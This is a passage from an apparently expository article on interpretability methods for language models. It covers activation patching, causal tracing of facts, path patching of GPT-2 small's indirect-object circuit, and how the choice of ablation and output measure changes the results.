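| From all text after the images to distractors | 47% | 5% | +890 |
| From the final position to distractors | 3% | 2% | about 0 |
| From each image to everything before it | 10% | 57% | −2,100 |

Judging the intervention requires both percentages. A change that scrambles the model's answers will turn some wrong ones into right ones, so the repair rate can be high even if the intervention is harmful. The rate of new errors can be low because the intervention has no effect. The group sizes also matter, since the second group, the answers that were originally right, is almost twice as large as the first, and equal percentages would therefore mean a net loss.

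Counting only repaired answers can make the worse intervention look better, as it does on the BLINK benchmark. Preventing each image from attending to earlier content repaired about 47 of the wrong answers there (53%) but broke about 103 correct ones. Blocking attention from text to distractors repaired slightly fewer, about 44 (49%), but broke only about 11.

The first intervention also cuts every image, including the relevant one, off from the system prompt and the first token, so some of the damage may come from losing an attention sink. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that images interfere with each other only through text. Training can also change the result. When Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a similar mask in layers 14 to 27, its average accuracy with distractors was 67.0%, about the same as the 66.6% it reached with the same training data and no mask.

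The distractors seem to affect the question's tokens first, mostly in the middle of the network, and influence the answer through them. The best evidence for this route is the difference between the two knockouts of attention from text to distractors. Blocking this attention only at the final position repaired 3% of the wrong answers, even when the researchers blocked it in every layer. Blocking it for all the text after the images repaired 57% when applied in every layer, 47% in the middle layers, 19% in layers 0 to 8 and 7% in layers 18 to 27.

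## How does activation patching test heads, MLP blocks and residual states?

Activation patching is more selective than blocking attention, which removes everything that would have travelled along a link. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one chosen respect and copies an internal value from one run into the other. Salazar and colleagues did this by replacing the hidden states of a question's tokens with those from a run on a different image.

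### Three runs and a recovery score

*PatchLens* (2026), a project to make such methods usable by non-experts, explains activation patching with two prompts about landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the contrasting run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
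3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If the output moves towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the movement as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

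$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{contrasting}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{contrasting}}}$$

Let $m$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If $m$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the contrasting run and 1 in the patched run, the recovery is $(1+2)/(4+2) = 0.5$, so patching one activation restored half of the difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean value. The score can fall outside this range, for example if the patch pushes the model further towards "Rome".

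Dividing by the gap makes results comparable across prompts and models, but it exaggerates chance shifts when the gap is small. If the clean and contrasting values are 0.1 apart, a chance shift of 0.2 counts as a recovery of 2.

The patched activation can be a residual state, the output of one attention head or the output of an MLP block. A high recovery for a residual state shows that the state contains the information but not which component supplied it. If the prompts differ in only one token, restoring that token's embedding gives a recovery of exactly 1, because it turns the contrasting prompt into the clean one. Restoring the last position's state after the final layer also gives 1, because the model computes the logits from that state alone. A sweep over the layers and positions in between is more informative, because it shows at which layers the information leaves the landmark's name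 and reaches the end of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with residual states to find the relevant region, then patching single heads or MLP blocks.

### What a contrasting pair can reveal

A patch has an effect only if the component's value differs between the two prompts. A head with the same output on both has zero recovery, no matter how much the model depends on it.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It can't find components that recognise a question about political leaders, or that prepare the model to name a country, because the model uses them equally on both prompts. To find the part of a model that selects which fact to recall, a researcher could instead compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum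 is in the country of".

The sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk allows several contrasts, each testing for different information. The table is adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda's list. In the clean prompt, the names appear in the order "John and Mary … John", and the answer is "Mary".

| Contrasting prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer's name, but not its position | Information about the name |
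| John and Mary … Mary | The answer's name and its position | Information about either |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Detection of the repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names, and no name occurs twice | Most components that handle the names |

These changes don't affect the grammar, so they won't show why the model expects a name after "to". The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, or a state copied from one prompt would be inserted at a position with a different role in the other.

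Small changes are better for exploring because they narrow down what a component responds to. To check a complete explanation, researchers need contrasts that vary everything the explanation covers.

### AND gates and OR gates

Putting a clean state into the contrasting run, as in the Colosseum example, is called denoising. Noising means putting a contrasting state into the clean run and measuring how much of the correct behaviour is lost. With the same numbers, if the contrasting state lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the contribution score is 3.

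Patching in the two directions can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with three components, A, B and C, of which only C affects the output directly. All three are on in the clean run and off in the contrasting run. In an AND gate, C is on only if both A and B are on. In an OR gate, C is on if either A or B is on.

| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting A into the clean run | C switches off | C stays on |
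| Clean A into the contrasting run | C stays off | C switches on |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A, so noising finds both inputs of an AND gate and denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate. Noising misses the inputs of an OR gate because the unpatched input keeps C on, and denoising misses the inputs of an AND gate because the unpatched input keeps C off. Patching C itself works in either direction.

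In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words. The contrasting prompt consists of random words. Patching the neuron's clean value into the run on that prompt is enough to restore "Prize", while patching in only the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output, so someone who patched only in this direction might wrongly conclude that the neuron alone produces the prediction.

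Noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary when everything else is intact. Denoising tests whether that value is sufficient when everything else comes from the contrasting prompt, and neither result implies the other.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such gates in GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. They added a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately. They labelled a link between components AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did.

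They then removed one or two links into the same component. Removing the second link did little further damage at AND gates but much more at ADDER gates. The gate labels had been assigned by patching in two directions, not by removing links in pairs, so this result supports them. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of interchangeable parts, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

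The labels still depend on how large an effect has to be to count. If the cutoff is stricter for denoising than for noising, some ADDER links will look like AND links. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping about the same number of links from each direction. They also point out that most automatic circuit searches use only noising and therefore tend to miss some or all of the links in OR gates.

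### Causal tracing of facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing, one of the best-known applications of patching, to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is "The Space Needle" and the answer is "Seattle". The contrasting run used the same prompt but added noise to the subject's embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The researchers then restored one clean hidden state at a time in the noised run.

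Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27% to about 8%, a loss of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. This middle-layer effect was the new finding. States at the last position of the prompt also had large effects in the final layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

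Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also introduced the severing test that Choe and colleagues later applied to other models. When they held the MLP blocks at their noisy outputs, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring states in higher layers did. Holding the attention blocks at their noisy outputs did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers use the subject's name to retrieve facts about it.

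These are averages, and some facts did not fit the pattern. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". The general pattern also appeared in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, although attention in the first layers seemed more important there.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models, including two that generate text by filling in masked words in any order. Every token in those two can attend to the whole subject, whereas under a causal mask the last subject token is the first that can. Yet early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject token were again the main site.

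However, the effect was weaker in LLaDA, a masked model the same size as LLaMA-3-8B. For facts that the model predicted with a probability of 50 to 60%, peak recovery was 19% in LLaDA and 76% in LLaMA-3-8B. Recall in the masked models therefore seems to be spread over more layers and positions. Qwen2.5-7B also had a smaller early attention effect, which agrees with Choe and colleagues' findings for Qwen models.

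### Does the traced layer show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also proposed that the weights of these MLP blocks store the facts. To test this, they developed ROME, which changes the second weight matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer for a subject, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over best to reworded prompts at about layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. This seemed to confirm where the facts are stored, although both results were averages.

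*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, applying ROME at nine layers. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, editing should work better at layers where recovery for that fact is high. The correlation between recovery and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

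Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing added so little partly because ROME's success varied little. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. This can't be the whole explanation, because tracing also added little in tests of other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

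The relationship was strongest when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. This goal closely matches the tracing experiment but has little practical use. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose five middle layers each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to an earlier layer that adds 8 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer without changing what those five layers contribute. Tracing would therefore correctly find the middle layers even though editing a different layer works.

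On this view, causal tracing measures where a model carries information about a fact during one forward pass. It doesn't identify the weights that store the fact or the best place to change it. A successful edit doesn't confirm a trace either, since the same edit might have worked in many other layers. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to MLP blocks and to the subject's last token, where editing works better on average.

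The layer where tracing finds the largest effect can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports a peak at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third phrasing. One fact is weak evidence of how common this is, but the model's weights are the same for all three prompts, so the peak probably doesn't simply mark where the fact is stored.

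Later results leave open the possibility that tracing and editing are linked. In LLaDA, Park and Jo found that the layers with high average recovery were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the other masked model, the two patterns diverged after the early-to-middle layers. These comparisons average over many facts, as Meng and colleagues' did, so they don't contradict the fact-by-fact result.

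A more detailed analysis of the mechanism may be a better way to choose where to edit a model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), edits to facts about athletes did the least damage to the model's other abilities when researchers chose the location by manually analyzing how the model retrieves those facts, rather than by causal tracing. On CounterFact, the choice of location made little difference to the model's general knowledge.

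### The indirect-object task

Causal tracing identifies a region of the network, whereas Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a whole behaviour in terms of individual heads. They studied how GPT-2 small predicts the final name in sentences such as one where John gives a bottle of milk to Mary. Mary is the indirect object, and can be identified by the simple rule of choosing the name that occurs only once in the sentence.

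The prompts were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study the model's mistakes and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two percentages may differ because the correct name can have a higher logit than the other name but a lower one than a word such as "the".

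Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 heads were relevant and sorted them into seven classes. The table describes them for a prompt that begins "John and Mary".

| Class | Heads | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
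| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Signal the repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Last | Steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Last | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Last | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Last | Take over the copying if researchers remove the Name Mover Heads |

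The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject, here John.

### Path patching between two components

Ordinary patching can't separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components, because changing a head affects everything after it. If patching head A lowers the logit difference by 2, A might contribute all of that through a later head B, or it might contribute 1.5 directly and 0.5 through B.

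Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell such cases apart. It changes what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver, and leaves the sender's other connections unchanged. Their contrasting prompt was the same sentence with three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob … Charlie". The method takes four runs.

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save its activations.
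2. Run it on the original prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from the contrasting run. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLP blocks respond, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the logit difference.

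In the example, if A acts only through B, patching the path from A to the logits changes nothing, and patching the path from A to B lowers the logit difference by 2. If A also contributes by itself, patching these paths lowers the difference by 1.5 and 0.5, respectively. A "direct" path in this method excludes only other attention heads. It can still pass through MLP blocks, because they respond in the third run.

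*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized the idea into a way to state and test claims about where a behaviour comes from. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that this version works for any number of paths.

### From the logits back to the names

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output, starting with the path from each head to the logits at the last position. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused large drops in the logit difference. On average, these heads placed 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They named these three heads Name Mover Heads. Patching two other heads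 raised the logit difference, which showed that those heads normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

The researchers next investigated why the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". They patched the paths from earlier heads to the Name Mover Heads' queries and identified the four S-Inhibition Heads. When they patched all four paths together, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

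The S-Inhibition Heads get their information from the second "John". Patching the paths into their values identified the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads, and then patching the paths into the Induction Heads' keys identified the Previous Token Heads.

Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching to learn what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on, replacing the heads' outputs with those from altered prompts. Outputs from a prompt with random names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, so the identity of the repeated name matters somewhat. Outputs from a prompt that swapped the first two names, but still repeated "John", lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. The heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred. A single contrasting prompt with three new names could not have shown this, because it changes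 both kinds of information at once.

Path patching also found heads that simpler patching missed. Zhang and Nanda patched the output of one head at a time, in prompts where they changed the second "John" to "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference as the output measure, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Mover Heads.

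### How complete is the circuit?

To test the circuit's 26 heads as a group, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses, such as the other half of an OR gate. The researchers therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Removing randomly chosen heads or whole classes of heads had similar effects on both. But when they searched for the combination of heads that produced the largest gap between the two logit differences, that gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full model evidently has ways to do the task that the circuit lacks.

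The account also leaves out the MLP blocks, which kept working normally in these tests. Removing any one of them usually did little harm, but removing all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. Because the averages came from sentences with the same grammar, heads outside the circuit could still carry the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John, but not why it predicts a name.

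Within that scope, the explanation correctly predicted when the model would make more errors. If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the increase.

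## How much does the score depend on the replacement and the output measure?

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing the other heads' outputs with averages. Earlier studies of attention heads had set outputs to zero. The same head can get very different scores under the two replacements.

### Deleting heads from translation models

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, deleted attention heads by multiplying their outputs by 0, without retraining the model. Before any deletions, their English-to-French model scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. When they deleted the encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time, only eight deletions changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it.

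This doesn't mean that all of the other 88 heads could be removed together. When Michel and colleagues deleted heads throughout the network, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably fell. Most layers still worked with a single head, but leaving only one in the last encoder-decoder attention layer lowered the score by 13.56 points.

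In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads by giving each encoder head a trainable gate and penalising the model for keeping gates open. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15, and removing 44 of 48 from a model for subtitles lowered it by 0.25. The last heads to be removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

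But the encoder's other weights kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over the deleted heads' functions. With fixed weights, Michel and colleagues' model dropped to a BLEU of around 30 when it kept 20% of its encoder self-attention heads. Voita and colleagues' model kept 21% with almost no loss in BLEU. The models and languages differ, but retraining probably explains much of the gap. The gate experiment shows how few heads an encoder needs when its other weights can adapt, but it doesn't measure how much each head contributed to the original model.

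A head's output also has to be zeroed before it is mixed with the output of other heads. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers, and an output matrix then mixes all 768. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that zeroing 64 numbers after this matrix removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

### What each replacement removes

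A component's value on prompt $x$ can be split into its average over some set of prompts and the remainder:

$$c(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain why ablation methods disagree. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, the part that varies between prompts. The table also covers the other common replacements.

| Replacement | New value | What it removes | State it creates |
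|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The average and the variation | Possibly one the component never produces |
| Mean | $\mu$ | The variation | A blend that may match no real prompt |
| Resample | $c(x')$, from a random prompt | The variation, but it inserts another prompt's | A normal value that may contradict the rest of the prompt |
| Gaussian noise | $c(x)$ plus random numbers | Part of the information, depending on the noise | Usually one that no text produces |
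| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | The variation | Possibly one that no text produces |

Activation patching from a matched prompt is a more selective form of resampling, since it removes only what differs between the two prompts.

Suppose a model chooses between "Mary", "John" and "the", and each name is correct on half the prompts. One head adds 6 to the correct name's logit and 5 to the other name's. When Mary is correct, the rest of the model supplies logits of 1 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 3 for "the". When John is correct, the two names' logits are swapped. With the head included, the logits when Mary is correct are 7, 5 and 3.

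| Head's output for (Mary, John) | Probability of "Mary" | Score in log-probability | Score in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (6, 5) | 0.87 | – | – |
| Zero: (0, 0) | 0.11 | 2.03 | 1 |
| Mean: (5.5, 5.5) | 0.72 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Resample: (6, 5) or (5, 6) | 0.87 or 0.49 | 0.29 on average | 1 on average |
| Optimal: (5.81, 5.81) | 0.72 | 0.19 | 1 |

The head's output includes a large constant, 5.5 for each name, which makes the model more likely to predict a name. Zeroing the head removes this constant, so the score counts it as part of the head's contribution. Most of the score of 2.03 comes from "the" becoming the most likely word, rather than from the model confusing Mary and John. Mean ablation keeps the constant and measures only the loss of information about which name is right.

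The logit difference gives the same score every time because the constant raises both names' logits equally and cancels. It cancels exactly only because the head acts directly on the logits. If later layers also depend on the head's output, removing the constant can change the logit difference too.

None of the replacements is entirely natural. The head never outputs (0, 0) or (5.5, 5.5), and it outputs (5, 6) only when the rest of the model also favours John.

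The choice of replacement doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

Rankings of heads can be more sensitive to the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated GPT-2 small's heads one at a time to find its backup heads. The chance that a backup head ranked above a non-backup head was 0.60 with zeroing, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with Gaussian replacement and 0.75 with mean ablation, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

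### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. It can delete information the model needs, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. In the example, resampling does both on half of the prompts, because (5, 6) removes the information that Mary is correct and adds misleading evidence for John.

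To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component's value with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x, \text{do}(c=a))\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

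The best constant provably does the least average damage of any replacement chosen independently of the prompt. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can do better. Resampling draws a constant at random, and the average damage over many constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any damage beyond this minimum must therefore come from what the replacement inserts.

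On the task with John and Mary, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small did only 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. It did 89% as much damage as substituting the value from a matched prompt with different names. Its ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zeroing.

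Small circuits also scored better under optimal ablation. With 1,000 connections kept and the rest ablated, the best circuit's KL divergence was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. Li and Janson note that Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit is nearly the best for its size under optimal ablation, whereas under other methods there are smaller circuits with about 85% less damage. They count this in favour of their method, but this assumes that the hand-made circuit is close to the truth, and Wang and colleagues had found large gaps in it in their own tests.

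Ablating most of a network this way also calls for caution because it means training many constants on the task. The constants can't determine which name is right for a given prompt, but they can put the rest of the model in a helpful state, such as one that favors a name as the next word. Some of a circuit's success may then come from the trained constants rather than the components it keeps.

### Noise or another word?

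Meng and colleagues hid a fact's subject with noise, but a researcher can also swap in another subject, as in the Colosseum example. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring early-to-middle MLP blocks produced a clear peak around layer 16. With a replacement subject, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper pattern.

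They found evidence that the noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism. On ordinary prompts with John and Mary, the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the heads attend to John instead. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' clean outputs recovered 49% of the logit difference after noise, compared with 104% after word replacement.

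A low recovery score under noise can mean that the noise also broke something else. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise when suitable replacements exist. The choice of word to replace also matters. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" rather than the second "John" revealed all three Name Mover Heads, not just one, with almost every combination of method and measure.

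Li and Janson tried a third option, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant. They trained it on 60% of their facts and tested it on the rest. At the prompt's last position, restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% for any five layers under noise. In the middle layers, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The measured effect is more concentrated with the constant, but that doesn't necessarily make the measurement more accurate.

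### When the measure hides a component

Probability can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda show this with one of the Negative Name Mover Heads. After they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring the head lowered it by 0.022, which was most of the possible drop but less than the 0.027 cutoff for detecting a negative effect. They did detect the head using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

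When the contrasting prompt used three unrelated names, the original answer's probability was only 0.0005, and neither negative head could be detected from probability. In the experiments on facts, the choice of measure also changed where the effect seemed to occur. With replacement words, the effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

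A head that raises every name's logit equally doesn't change the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage for studying how the model picks between two names, but it would be a serious fault in a study of why the model predicts a name at all. KL divergence would register such a head because it covers the whole vocabulary, though it doesn't show whether the change helped the correct answer.

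Accuracy also has a lower limit. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. A researcher who found that ablating some heads lowered accuracy on copying but not on arithmetic might wrongly conclude that those heads are specialised for copying.

### How far a circuit's score can move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into a test of a circuit:

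- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a unit's whole output, a single connection or a path
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a contrasting one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got results above 100% and below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when every position was ablated instead of only those outside the circuit. The test that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which involves specific connections at specific positions, gave a median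 well above 100%, so the circuit's logit difference in favor of the correct name was typically larger than the full model's.

The score even depends on whether averaging across prompts comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given their circuit a substantially higher score.

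Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Division by a logit difference close to zero can explain the extreme values, but not the spread within the middle half. A good average therefore doesn't show that the circuit works on most prompts.

In another case, the replacement inserted an answer. A circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's values with averages, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, its accuracy was 0%, because those values pointed to the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% with this replacement. This result doesn't refute its developers' account, because they were looking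 for where the model recalls the sport, not every component involved.

Miller and colleagues also examined tiny Transformers whose weights come from a known program instead of training. In one, a connection carries only each token's position in the sequence. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves the information intact and the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but they had used resampling and been checked against reference circuits defined by zeroing. When the reference circuits matched the type of replacement and all three methods tested connections, they found exactly the correct circuits.

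Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher has also chosen the ablation.

### Patching a single direction

A residual state carries many kinds of information, and replacing all of it can't isolate one. A subspace patch changes only the part along chosen directions. For one direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, the patch from prompt A into prompt B is

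$$\tilde{h}_B = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

If $h_A$ is (5, 2), $h_B$ is (1, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), the patched state is (5, 4). Patching a single neuron is the special case in which $v$ points along that neuron's axis, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes.

Researchers often find the direction $v$ by distributed alignment search, which trains $v$ so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a direction found this way may affect the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

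They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero in normal use, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the patch moves part of that difference into the second unit, which can affect the output. Patching the first or second unit alone would leave the output unchanged.

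Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names, once inside the MLP block of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP block has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on later computation. The table also gives results for each direction's connected part, which is what remains after removing the part that has no such effect.

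| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the block's whole hidden state slightly helped the model. The residual direction kept its effect without its ignored part. No part of the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so for this test Makelov and colleagues treated a part as ignored if it didn't affect the queries of the three Name Mover Heads. The residual direction was also similar to the direction that most strongly shifts these heads' attention, with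 a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

They also replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a successful patch alone can't show that the block contains any.

The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not found them. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits to an MLP block are often nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction. Such an edit can create a new pathway whether or not the block stored the fact.

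### Is it an illusion?

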